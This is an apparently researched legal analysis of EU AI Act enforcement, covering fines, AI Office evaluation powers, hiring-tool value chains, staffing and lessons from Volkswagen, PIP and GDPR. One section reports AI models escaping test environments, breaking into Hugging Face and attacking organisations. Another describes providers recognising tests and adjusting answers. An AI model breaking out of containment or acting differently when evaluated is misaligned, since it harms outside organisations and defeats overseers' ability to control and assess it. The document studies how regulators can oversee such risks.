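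The AI Office's fines follow the levels in Article 99, but it can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any provision that applies to it, even one that Article 99 doesn't list. If the German company failed to report a serious incident, the AI Office could therefore fine it up to €60 million, whatever national law provides.

The AI Office can also impose periodic penalties, which build up each day until the company complies. They can compel a company to answer a binding request, submit to an inspection, keep its commitments or carry out an order. The limit per day is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". For the German company, with its turnover of €2 billion a year, this gives

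€2,000,000,000 ÷ 365 × 0.05 ≈ €274,000 a day.

The legislature almost certainly didn't mean the 5% to apply to the whole year's turnover, which would make the limit €100 million a day, although a very literal reader could interpret it that way. At €274,000 a day, the company would owe as much as its maximum fine of €60 million after about seven months, so it could afford to stall for a few weeks but not for long.

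The AI Office must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches, including the company's name and any penalty. Articles 79 to 83 do not require national authorities to do the same. A woman suing an employer for discrimination could therefore find and cite an AI Office decision about the hiring tool more easily than an order from the Bundesnetzagentur.

### When a national authority asks the AI Office to act

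The AI Office has four months to reply to a national authority's formal request to act against a company. If the Spanish agency AESIA sent a request about the rebuilt CV tool on 1 February 2028, the AI Office would have to tell it by 1 June whether it intended to use its powers and, if not, why.

The deadline applies only to this statement of intent. The AI Office must then report major developments, which, according to the amendment's recitals, include opening proceedings, imposing a fine and withdrawing the system. It has no deadline for finishing the case. In the meantime, AESIA can check how Spanish employers use the tool but can't order the company to change it. Article 75 gives AESIA no way to appeal if the AI Office declines.

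Article 75a lets national authorities send a less formal request. They need only "reason to suspect" a breach, rather than the "well-founded and sufficient reasons" a formal request requires. The article sets no deadline for a reply, so an authority with decent evidence should use the formal route.

### Investigating a model

Under *Article 88*, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties of model providers and entrusts this work to the AI Office. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it and inform companies that build on it, with some exceptions for open-source models. Article 55 adds duties for models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Their providers must assess and reduce these risks, report serious incidents and keep the models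 secure. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The main powers are in the European Commission's *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
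|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand the model's documentation and any additional information | The additional information is necessary to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or through independent experts | Earlier information was insufficient, or the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require compliance, reduction of a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
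| Fine (Article 101) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before each of the first three steps. During the dialogue about measures, a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 93 lets the Commission require whatever is needed to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it omits Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. To make a provider reduce a systemic risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also take the much blunter step of restricting or withdrawing the model.

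Under Article 101, a provider that misleads the Commission about its model faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the underlying rules, so it can't lower its maximum fine by lying, as the German company could under Article 99. However, Article 101 mentions periodic penalties only in a sentence about how to set their amount, and doesn't clearly give the Commission the power to impose them. A provider that delays access to its model may therefore face one large fine but no daily penalty.

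### Access to the model, up to an employee's level

Article 92 mentions access through an API, "further appropriate technical means" and source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out what this can include:

- the model's weights;
- its source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running;
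- every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

The Commission's access to a model must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so it couldn't demand the weights to check a copyright notice. The provider must remove any obstacle that would materially impede the work. The Commission can set minimum speeds, so that a provider can't offer a connection too slow for thousands of tests. It can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise the tests and adjust the model's answers.

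In an evaluation under Article 92, the Commission would choose the questions and could demand access to the model. OpenAI set much tighter limits when it let outside researchers investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Independent experts can do the testing. The Commission has to consider any contracts they had with model providers in at least the previous 12 months when judging their independence. This could rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, because providers hire them to test models before release.

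The Commission can also order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if the evidence at first sight shows an infringement. Once the Commission has sent preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

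A provider might challenge the interim measures in court. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and a temporary ban is arguably neither. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how it can do so quickly.

The table compares these powers with those over systems.

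| Power | National authority, high-risk system | AI Office, system on the provider's own model | AI Office, general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obtain source code | As a last resort | As a last resort | Yes, in an evaluation |
| Obtain model weights | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, in an evaluation |
| Use the hosting infrastructure with an employee's access | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, in an evaluation |
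| Enter premises | Yes, under national rules | Yes, in the EU | Not mentioned |
| Impose daily penalties | Depends on national law | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | No clear power |
| Maximum fine for false answers | €7.5 million or 1% | €7.5 million or 1% | €15 million or 3% |

The implementing regulation lists source code and weights separately, which suggests the Commission considers them different things. This slightly strengthens the argument that the last-resort conditions for source code don't cover the weights of a high-risk system. But the regulation applies only to models, and the Commission's choice of words can't bind a court interpreting Article 74.

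### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

Suppose the German company licenses a language model from an American developer instead of training its own. The tool sends each CV and job advertisement to the model with instructions to score the applicant from 0 to 100. The Bundesnetzagentur supervises the tool, but the American developer made some of the choices that determine the scores.

| Design choice | Who made it | Who supervises that company |
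|---|---|---|
| Instructions and scoring scale | German company | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Cut-off | German company | Bundesnetzagentur |
| Text the model learned from | Model's developer | AI Office |
| Which answers the developer rewarded in training | Model's developer | AI Office |
| When a new version replaces the old one | Model's developer, unless the contract fixes the version | AI Office |

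If the tool scores women with career breaks too low, the German company is responsible even if the model caused the error. This gives the authority one company to hold to account, and it gives buyers a reason to ask model developers difficult questions. But a small software company can hardly force a large developer to answer.

The Act deals with this mainly through Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on information and technical access. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 25*, now expressly includes suppliers of AI models. The exception for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models. The amendment also introduced fines for breaches of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, a news item from the regulatory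 news service MLex, reported the inclusion of model suppliers and the fines while the amendment was still being negotiated.

For the CV tool, a useful agreement would have the developer share its own bias tests and known weaknesses, and give advance notice of updates. Without that notice, an update could unexpectedly change the tool's scores even though the German company had changed nothing. The agreement could also let the company keep using a version it had already tested.

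Article 25(4) is in the part of the Act on high-risk systems, not the chapter on models, which only the Commission enforces. A national authority could therefore probably fine a model developer that refused to make the agreement it requires, although the authority couldn't supervise the model itself. The duty applies to hiring tools from December 2027, so no authority has tested this reading.

Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) examines where these contracts may fail. The paper comes from the think tank CERRE, in a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Companies like these have an interest in limiting what suppliers must disclose. One example in the paper is an AI agent that analyses job applications, combining several models and looking up information through outside web services while it runs. The agent's provider may not know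 all of its suppliers, who may not know that anyone uses their services for hiring.

Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the existing chain of contracts. If the German company bought access to the model through a cloud service, it would ask the cloud service, which would ask the developer. This is more practical than requiring a separate agreement with every company in the chain. But Article 25(4) barely addresses the links further up the chain, so the request could fail at the cloud service if its contract with the developer didn't cover such questions.

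He also argues that suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, unless they market their product for such uses or knowingly accept them. Article 25(2) already lets a company do this when someone else turns its ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, but Article 25(4) contains no such exception. Extending the exception to models would protect developers from duties they never expected, but it could also leave providers of hiring tools with few models they can lawfully use.

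Trade secrets are also likely to cause conflict. A developer may refuse to reveal its training data to a customer that also works with its competitors. Schnurr suggests that the developer could give the most sensitive information to a regulator instead, but he notes that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for this, because it requires the developer to give the information to the provider of the high-risk system.

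### What the Bundesnetzagentur can find out about the model

Article 53 requires two sets of documentation. The set for authorities must describe the model's key design choices, the reasons for them and what the model optimises for. The set for companies that build on the model covers its capabilities and limitations, how to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data, but need not give reasons for design choices. The German company could comply fully and still be unable to tell the Bundesnetzagentur why the model penalises career breaks.

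The Bundesnetzagentur can test whether the model contributes to the gap between women and men without the developer's help. It could run the same 3,000 CVs through the tool with two different models, keeping everything else the same. If the gap disappeared with the second model, the first model would be contributing to it. The test wouldn't reveal why, but it would show that the German company could have chosen a better component, which may be enough to argue that a smaller gap was technically feasible.

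To find the cause, the Bundesnetzagentur can request the fuller documentation, since Article 53 entitles national authorities as well as the AI Office to ask for it. If the developer refuses, only the Commission can enforce the duty to provide it. The Bundesnetzagentur can then ask the AI Office for the information under Article 75(3), which gives the Office 30 days to reply. Under Article 88(2), it can also ask the Commission to use its powers over models, for example to evaluate the model with access to its weights. This second request must be necessary and proportionate to the authority's own tasks, and there is no deadline for a reply.

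The German company can also complain through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which is open to companies that build on a model and believe its developer has breached Articles 53 to 55. If a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before deciding to close them without a fine. Still, a company may hesitate to complain about a supplier it depends on.

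Even if this cooperation works, the authorities may have no direct way to correct the model. The Bundesnetzagentur can order the German company to add safeguards, switch models or withdraw the tool, but it can't order the developer to retrain the model. The Commission can enforce the developer's duties under Articles 53 and 55, but Article 53 requires documentation, not fair treatment of job applicants. Unless the bias amounted to a systemic risk, the developer might have broken no rule in Chapter V, even though its choices caused the discrimination. It would then have mainly commercial reasons to fix the model, and other companies could keep building hiring tools on it until an authority checked each one.

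### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first known cases under the model rules followed two incidents in summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), relying on a Euronews report, says the AI Office asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

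Accounts differ on when the AI Office sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates them to October. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models. If OpenAI and Anthropic were among those providers, their requests went out by that day, possibly in August or September. The 14 October date emphasised in some coverage is that of the Euronews report and of a speech in which Virkkunen mentioned the requests without naming the companies.

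The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected organisations in the EU.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc quotes a Commission spokesperson saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. As of early December, it had therefore not opened formal proceedings or accused either company of a breach.

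### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Lawyers have questioned whether the Act applies, because both incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. If the agents ran on unreleased models, the companies could argue that these weren't yet "general-purpose AI models" under the Act, so their providers owed no duties for them. They could also argue that fines for accidents in testing would discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities or reporting what they find.

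However, there are good arguments that the Act covers work done before a model is released. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports this view because it requires providers to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. The European Commission says a provider must also report a top-tier model once it knows it is building one, so at least one duty can begin before release.

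Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. An agent that breaks into another organisation's computers is plainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act defines real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, and the companies could say they never intended to test anything on Hugging Face's servers.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, says that a company places its model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Commission could argue that agents working inside a laboratory are already in service. However, the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, which would hardly cover a test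 in the United States.

The answer may depend on whether each model was already on the EU market. If it was, the exemption for work before release wouldn't apply. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024) quotes a recital under which a provider must comply with the Act once it releases a model after research. If the tests showed that a model could break out of its environment, the provider would have to take this risk into account on release, even if the Act didn't cover the tests.

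The information requests seem legally safe either way. Both companies have models on the EU market, and the Commission can ask for whatever it needs to assess how they manage those models' risks. A fine for the break-ins themselves would be much easier to challenge.

Both cases concern general-purpose models, not high-risk systems. A decision would interpret Article 55 and the research exemption, but it wouldn't settle how representative a hiring tool's data must be or how large a gap between women and men is acceptable. The cases could still show whether the AI Office uses its right to employee-level access or relies on what the companies send it.

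## Staff, expertise and the record of comparable regulators

To use any of these powers, an authority needs people who can read a provider's file, rerun its tests and defend the findings in court. Germany calculated in June 2026 that its main supervisor would need 45 posts for the AI Act. The two AI Office teams closest to enforcement had 72 staff in July. No authority has yet supervised a hiring tool under the Act, so the best evidence on whether these staff numbers are enough comes from older EU regimes for cars, medical devices and personal data.

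### What the Act requires

Article 70 requires each member state to give its authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. Their permanent staff must together understand AI technology, data, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, safety risks and the relevant standards. Member states must review these needs every year and report to the Commission every two years. Article 64(3) covers the AI Office's resources. Neither article sets a minimum number of staff.

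National authorities do much more than investigate providers. Zenner (2024), in *The AI Act*, counted 88 national-level responsibilities, including 55 categories of enforcement activity. Many are clerical, such as registering notices from importers and employers. The 2026 amendment has changed some of them, but an authority with 30 officials will still have far fewer than 30 investigators.

Too few staff can also lead to requests being approved by default. Under the German bill, a company's request to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions could count as approved if the authority didn't answer in time. The state government of Hessen cited this rule in its comments on the bill. It supported giving most of the work to one agency, but only if that agency built up enough staff and expertise.

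### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the safety team had over 40. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

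That expertise suits the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, but it is less obviously suited to deciding whether a hiring tool's training data are representative. The European Commission seems to know this. Its July recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), seeks security and safety specialists, but also auditors and social scientists who can design experiments and surveys.

The call is expected to lead to about 40 jobs during 2027, if the budget allows. Soares reports a proposal for 38 additional employees, probably for largely the same jobs. In November 2025 the plan was for 53 staff, according to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), but that figure included people for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out systems under supervision.

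The terms may put off the people the Office most needs. Recruits must be EU citizens and start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. A machine-learning engineer could learn how to investigate model developers and then have to leave when the contract runs out, quite possibly to join one of those developers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* argues that the EU's bureaucracy is holding the Office back. It reports that two hiring rounds in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists.

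Outside estimates of how many staff the Office needs are much higher than its current headcount. In European Business Review in December 2024, the German MEP Axel Voss called for more than 200 people in the compliance and safety teams by the end of 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Both figures come from people who want strict enforcement and are not based on records of how long cases take.

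Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. That makes sense for catastrophic risks, but since the 2026 amendment the AI Office has also been solely responsible for supervising most systems that companies build on their own models. If the office followed Touzet's advice, a hiring tool that a company built on its own model might go uninspected for years, and no national authority could intervene.

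### Posts and budgets in four member states

Germany has published the most detailed figures. *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses* (Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues, 2026), a report from the German parliament's budget committee, sets out what each federal body would need.

| Federal body | Calculated need |
|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur | 35.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts |
| Federal Office for Information Security | 13 posts |
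| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 posts |
| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 posts |
| Federal data protection commissioner | About €1.0 million a year |

For the Bundesnetzagentur, this comes to about €6.6 million a year for the specialist work, including overheads, and €6.5 million for running costs such as software, a regulatory sandbox and a connection to the EU database. The committee put the cost of the law across all levels of government at €49.4 million a year. The federal states and municipalities bear two thirds of that, €33.1 million.

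These are calculated needs, and later budgets decide how many posts the agency gets. In August 2026, *Aufsicht ohne Aufseher* (Moraht, 2026) reported that the government planned no further posts for the Bundesnetzagentur's digital services area, despite its new tasks under several laws, and that the gap between staffing and the calculated need had become huge. An early draft of the German law had put the need at 99.7 specialist posts, almost three times the final figure, though the two versions may not cover quite the same tasks.

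Figures for the other three countries are older or harder to compare. When Spain chose A Coruña as the seat of its AI agency, AESIA, in December 2022, it planned for about 40 experts and had set aside an initial €5 million. The Dutch government gave its data protection authority €1 million in 2023 to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, rising to €3.6 million a year by 2026. That decision predates the AI Act, and the money covers only part of the work under it. Ireland divides the work among 15 existing bodies, so a single headcount would be a poor measure of how many people there can test a model.

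In *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that effective enforcement depends on member states resourcing their authorities adequately. The Commission has also had trouble with its own part of enforcement. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

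### How many systems there will be to supervise

There is no count of high-risk systems, because most providers don't have to register them until December 2027. The two best-known estimates give only the high-risk share of AI systems. In its impact assessment of April 2021, the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. In March 2023 the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 systems used in companies. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't classify the other 40%. Both estimates are older than the final text of the Act, and the 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component.

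The difference matters a great deal for staffing. Of a hypothetical 10,000 AI systems on the German market, 500 to 1,500 would be high-risk by the Commission's estimate. By appliedAI's estimate, at least 1,800 would be high-risk, and 5,800 if every unclear case were included.

Suppose also that 20 of the Bundesnetzagentur's specialists work on these systems, and that a thorough investigation takes four people three months, or one person-year. The agency could finish 20 investigations a year. It would investigate each system once every 25 years if there were 500 systems, and once every 290 years if there were 5,800. If the specialists instead spent one week on each provider's test reports, they could review roughly 900 providers a year, but they would have no time left to check whether the reports were true.

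A company deciding how much to spend on fairness might make a similar calculation. The German company's maximum fine for a badly designed CV tool is €60 million. If the chance of an investigation is one in 25 each year, the expected fine is at most €2.4 million a year. If the chance is one in 290, the expected fine is at most about €207,000 a year, which may well be less than the cost of collecting better training data. Complaints and sweeps would make an investigation more likely for the worst tools, so the real incentive should be somewhat stronger than this calculation suggests.

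An authority doesn't have to investigate everyone. In Burnat and Davidson's model of vendors' incentives, a vendor whose customers are completely locked in makes an effort of 0.18 plus whatever pressure independent audits add. The best level is 0.60, so audit pressure of 0.42 is enough, which is less than half the level in their example of a full reform. The units are abstract, so 0.42 can't be converted into a number of officials. Audit pressure stands for how often audits happen and how well they gather evidence, and in the model it combines with the size of the penalty. So a small authority can make up for some missing staff with large fines, provided its evidence survives an appeal.

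### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen hid a design choice from its supervisors for years. The engine software in its diesel cars used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to recognise an official emissions test, and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. On the road, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, including about 8.5 million in the EU.

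EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 2007, and national authorities had to approve each type of car before sale. But the manufacturer knew every step of their laboratory test in advance. By 2011 the Commission's research centre had driven diesel cars with portable instruments and measured emissions far above the limits. A European Parliament committee of inquiry concluded in 2017 that no authority in the EU had searched for defeat devices before the scandal. The scandal came to light in the United States, where researchers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars on the road in 2013 for a non-profit group. The group published the results in 2014. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had emissions far over the limit.

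The European authorities therefore had a legal ban and a strong indication of violations, but did not investigate. More staff would have helped only if someone had told them to test cars on the road. The same could happen with hiring tools if authorities routinely rely on checking signed bias tests. A provider that knows which CVs the authority uses for testing could build a tool that does well on exactly those.

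AI supervisors have some advantages over car emissions regulators, above all access to the provider's documentation and training data. They can also run thousands of tests for what a few on-road emissions tests cost. But nitrogen oxides have a limit in milligrams per kilometre, so once someone measured Volkswagen's cars on the road, nobody could dispute whether the result was acceptable. An authority that finds a six-point gap between women and men in a hiring tool has no comparable limit to judge it against.

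The EU changed several things afterwards:

- Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as in the laboratory.
- Manufacturers must describe to the approval authority any strategy by which the software changes how the emission controls work.
- Since September 2020, member states have had to check at least one car for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, which for Germany means around 70 a year.
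- The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

The AI Act sets no minimum number of tests. A member state could go a year without testing any hiring tools and still argue that its checks were "adequate". A minimum would be crude, since an authority could meet it with easy cases, but it would at least force governments to pay for some testing.

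In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-693/18 that engine software can be an "element of design" under the emissions rules, so the ban on defeat devices applied to code as well as hardware. The AI Act regulates software directly, so authorities enforcing it don't need to establish that point again.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone in its approved design. Between 300,000 and 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, had approved PIP's quality system and visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit beforehand, and former employees later described hiding the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. The French medical products agency uncovered the fraud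 in March 2010, when it inspected the factory after a rise in reports of ruptured implants.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of a notified body. The Court ruled in February 2017 (case C-219/15) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but that if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The Court left it to national law to decide when a patient could claim damages. Schmitt lost in Germany that summer. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other women.

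This ruling concerned the old medical devices directive, but a court could easily reason the same way about notified bodies under the AI Act. The body that certifies a face recognition system would then be safe from liability as long as nothing looked suspicious. It has better means of detecting problems than TÜV Rheinland used, including access to training data. But the Act doesn't require any of the body's periodic audits to be unannounced.

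PIP sold a different product from the one it had described, and finding that out took a laboratory. With software, an inspector can compare the program on sale with the certified version file by file, in minutes. But the provider of an online system can hide a substitution more easily than PIP could, because it can replace the system overnight and restore the old version before an audit, whereas PIP's implants stayed in its patients.

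Surgeons noticed ruptured PIP implants, and their reports eventually led the French agency to the factory. Applicants rejected by a hiring tool have no comparable expert to notice a fault and report it. Hiring tools also aren't assessed by a notified body, so an authority has no outside assessor's file to consult, not even a superficial one. It is debatable whether this leaves applicants worse off than PIP's patients, because PIP's certificate gave patients and surgeons a false sense of security for over a decade, and Burnat and Davidson cite economic research showing that companies can capture the auditors who inspect them.

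In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced audits of medical device manufacturers and introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help examine a notified body. The medical devices regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires an unannounced audit at least every five years, with tests on samples. Many notified bodies left the market or took a long time to qualify under the stricter rules. Manufacturers then couldn't get certificates in time, so in 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. Stricter outside checks for hiring tools would probably face the same shortage of notified bodies.

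### Data protection across borders

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, resembles national supervision under the AI Act more closely than the other two regimes do. National authorities apply broad terms to companies that work across the whole EU, and can fine them a share of their worldwide turnover. According to a Commission count from July 2024, the authorities had issued more than 6,680 fines worth about €4.2 billion. Ireland's authority issued €2.8 billion of that, because many large American technology companies have their European headquarters there and the GDPR gives the lead role to the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters.

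The other authorities can object to the lead authority's draft decision. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board decides. This process made a large difference in three Irish cases.

| Case | Start | Final decision | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
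| Facebook, legal basis for advertising | May 2018 | January 2023 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook, data transfers to the United States | August 2020 | May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

The Facebook advertising case took more than four and a half years. The transfer case goes back further, to a 2013 complaint by the Austrian activist Max Schrems. Ireland's authority had about 30 staff in 2014 and more than 200 a decade later. The lack of staff explains some of the early delay, but not the size of the proposed fines, on which the Irish officials disagreed with their colleagues.

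Under the AI Act, no lead authority can hold up the others in this way. If the Irish authorities did nothing about a biased hiring tool, the German and Spanish ones could each open a case. But several small teams may investigate the same tool at the same time, and the Commission decides when they disagree.

The bottleneck could reappear in Brussels. The AI Office now supervises chatbots and hiring tools built on their provider's own model, in the same role that Ireland's data protection authority has for Facebook, but no other authorities can object to the AI Office's decisions.

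Evidence is probably easier to obtain under the AI Act than under data protection law. A data protection authority can demand personal data and enter premises, but the company doesn't have to keep a file that explains what its model optimises for. The AI Act requires technical documentation that covers this, which could save an investigator months. The documentation won't shorten the argument over what "acceptable" or "sufficiently representative" means, and arguments over equally open terms took up much of the time in the Facebook cases.

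To reduce the delays, the EU passed a new procedural law, which Marcelin mentions as part of the GDPR's system for cross-border cases. From April 2027, a data protection authority will normally have 15 months to finish a cross-border investigation, plus 12 more for a complex one. The AI Act has no deadline for the investigation stage, where GDPR cases lost most of their time.

### Brussels or the member states

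Supporters of central supervision point to the shortage of experts. Few people can both test a large model and write a decision that survives a court challenge, and AI companies can pay them far more than a ministry can. If each of the 27 member states wanted a team of ten, the EU would need 270 such people, many of them repeating each other's tests on the same software. A single team in Brussels could test a hiring tool once for all member states.

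Marcelin reports that researchers also worry about uneven enforcement, because the Act still leaves most supervision to the member states. The amendment's recitals call on authorities to avoid inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. A provider would face little risk of enforcement in a country with no authority, or with only one official who also has other duties.

Germany has had the same argument on a smaller scale. In evidence to the German parliament, Kilian (2026) supported the Bundesnetzagentur because companies nearly always use AI systems across state borders, so separate state authorities might develop different practices. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, the government gave two reasons in its first draft for not choosing the federal data protection commissioner. It wanted to avoid splitting responsibilities, and it said data protection authorities lack experience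 with product regulation.

The first argument for national and sector authorities is that they know the field. A banking supervisor already knows how lenders use credit scores. An authority in Madrid can read CVs and question employers in Spanish, and it knows which career breaks are common in Spain. Rejected applicants are also more likely to complain to an office in their own country, or to a trade union or equality body that regularly deals with that office. Sombetzki (2026) told the German parliament that data protection authorities should supervise the state's use of high-risk AI in sensitive areas, because that supervision has to be independent as well as competent.

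The Commission's independence is a weak point because its AI Office both promotes the development and use of AI in Europe and supervises the companies involved. The Commission may be reluctant to fine a European model developer it has just praised. Its recruitment call describes the AI Office as responsible for implementing the Act and for fostering trustworthy AI development, and the office's new lead scientific adviser works on innovation and adoption as well as on testing models.

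The Commission is also exposed to foreign pressure. Soares reports that after it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another digital law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. A data protection authority in a small country might find such a threat just as hard to resist, but with 27 authorities, another one can still bring the case.

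National authorities aren't always independent either. Germany's bill of March 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), would let the Bundesnetzagentur act against a federal tax authority's AI only with the finance ministry's agreement. If the two didn't agree in time, the case would pass to the ministry, which could in effect end up supervising its own tax offices. The bill would also set up an independent chamber for AI in policing, migration and the courts, which shows that the government could separate supervision from ministries when the Act required it.

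Central enforcement is not necessarily fast either. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years from opening its first formal case, against the social network X, to issuing its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. That still compares well with the Facebook cases, but the Commission had a much larger team for that law than the AI Office has for enforcement.

Treating the testing of a design and the supervision of its use as separate jobs resolves much of the disagreement. The CV tool's scoring model is the same in Berlin and Madrid, so it makes sense to test it once, with the best people available. Recruiters' use of the scores differs between employers, and a local authority is better placed to investigate it. The amended Act divides the work this way only when a system's provider also built the general-purpose model it runs on. The German company's original tool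 doesn't use a general-purpose model, so every national authority has to test its design for itself.

Authorities can share experts without giving up their powers. The German law creates a coordination centre at the Bundesnetzagentur. According to Schäfer and colleagues, the centre will offer the other German authorities training and recommendations on how to test systems. Article 84 of the AI Act lets the Commission designate testing facilities that advise national authorities, and the 60 experts on the scientific panel can also help. For a country that can afford only two or three AI specialists, sharing experts is probably the only way to examine a complicated model, though those specialists still have to know enough to ask for the right test.
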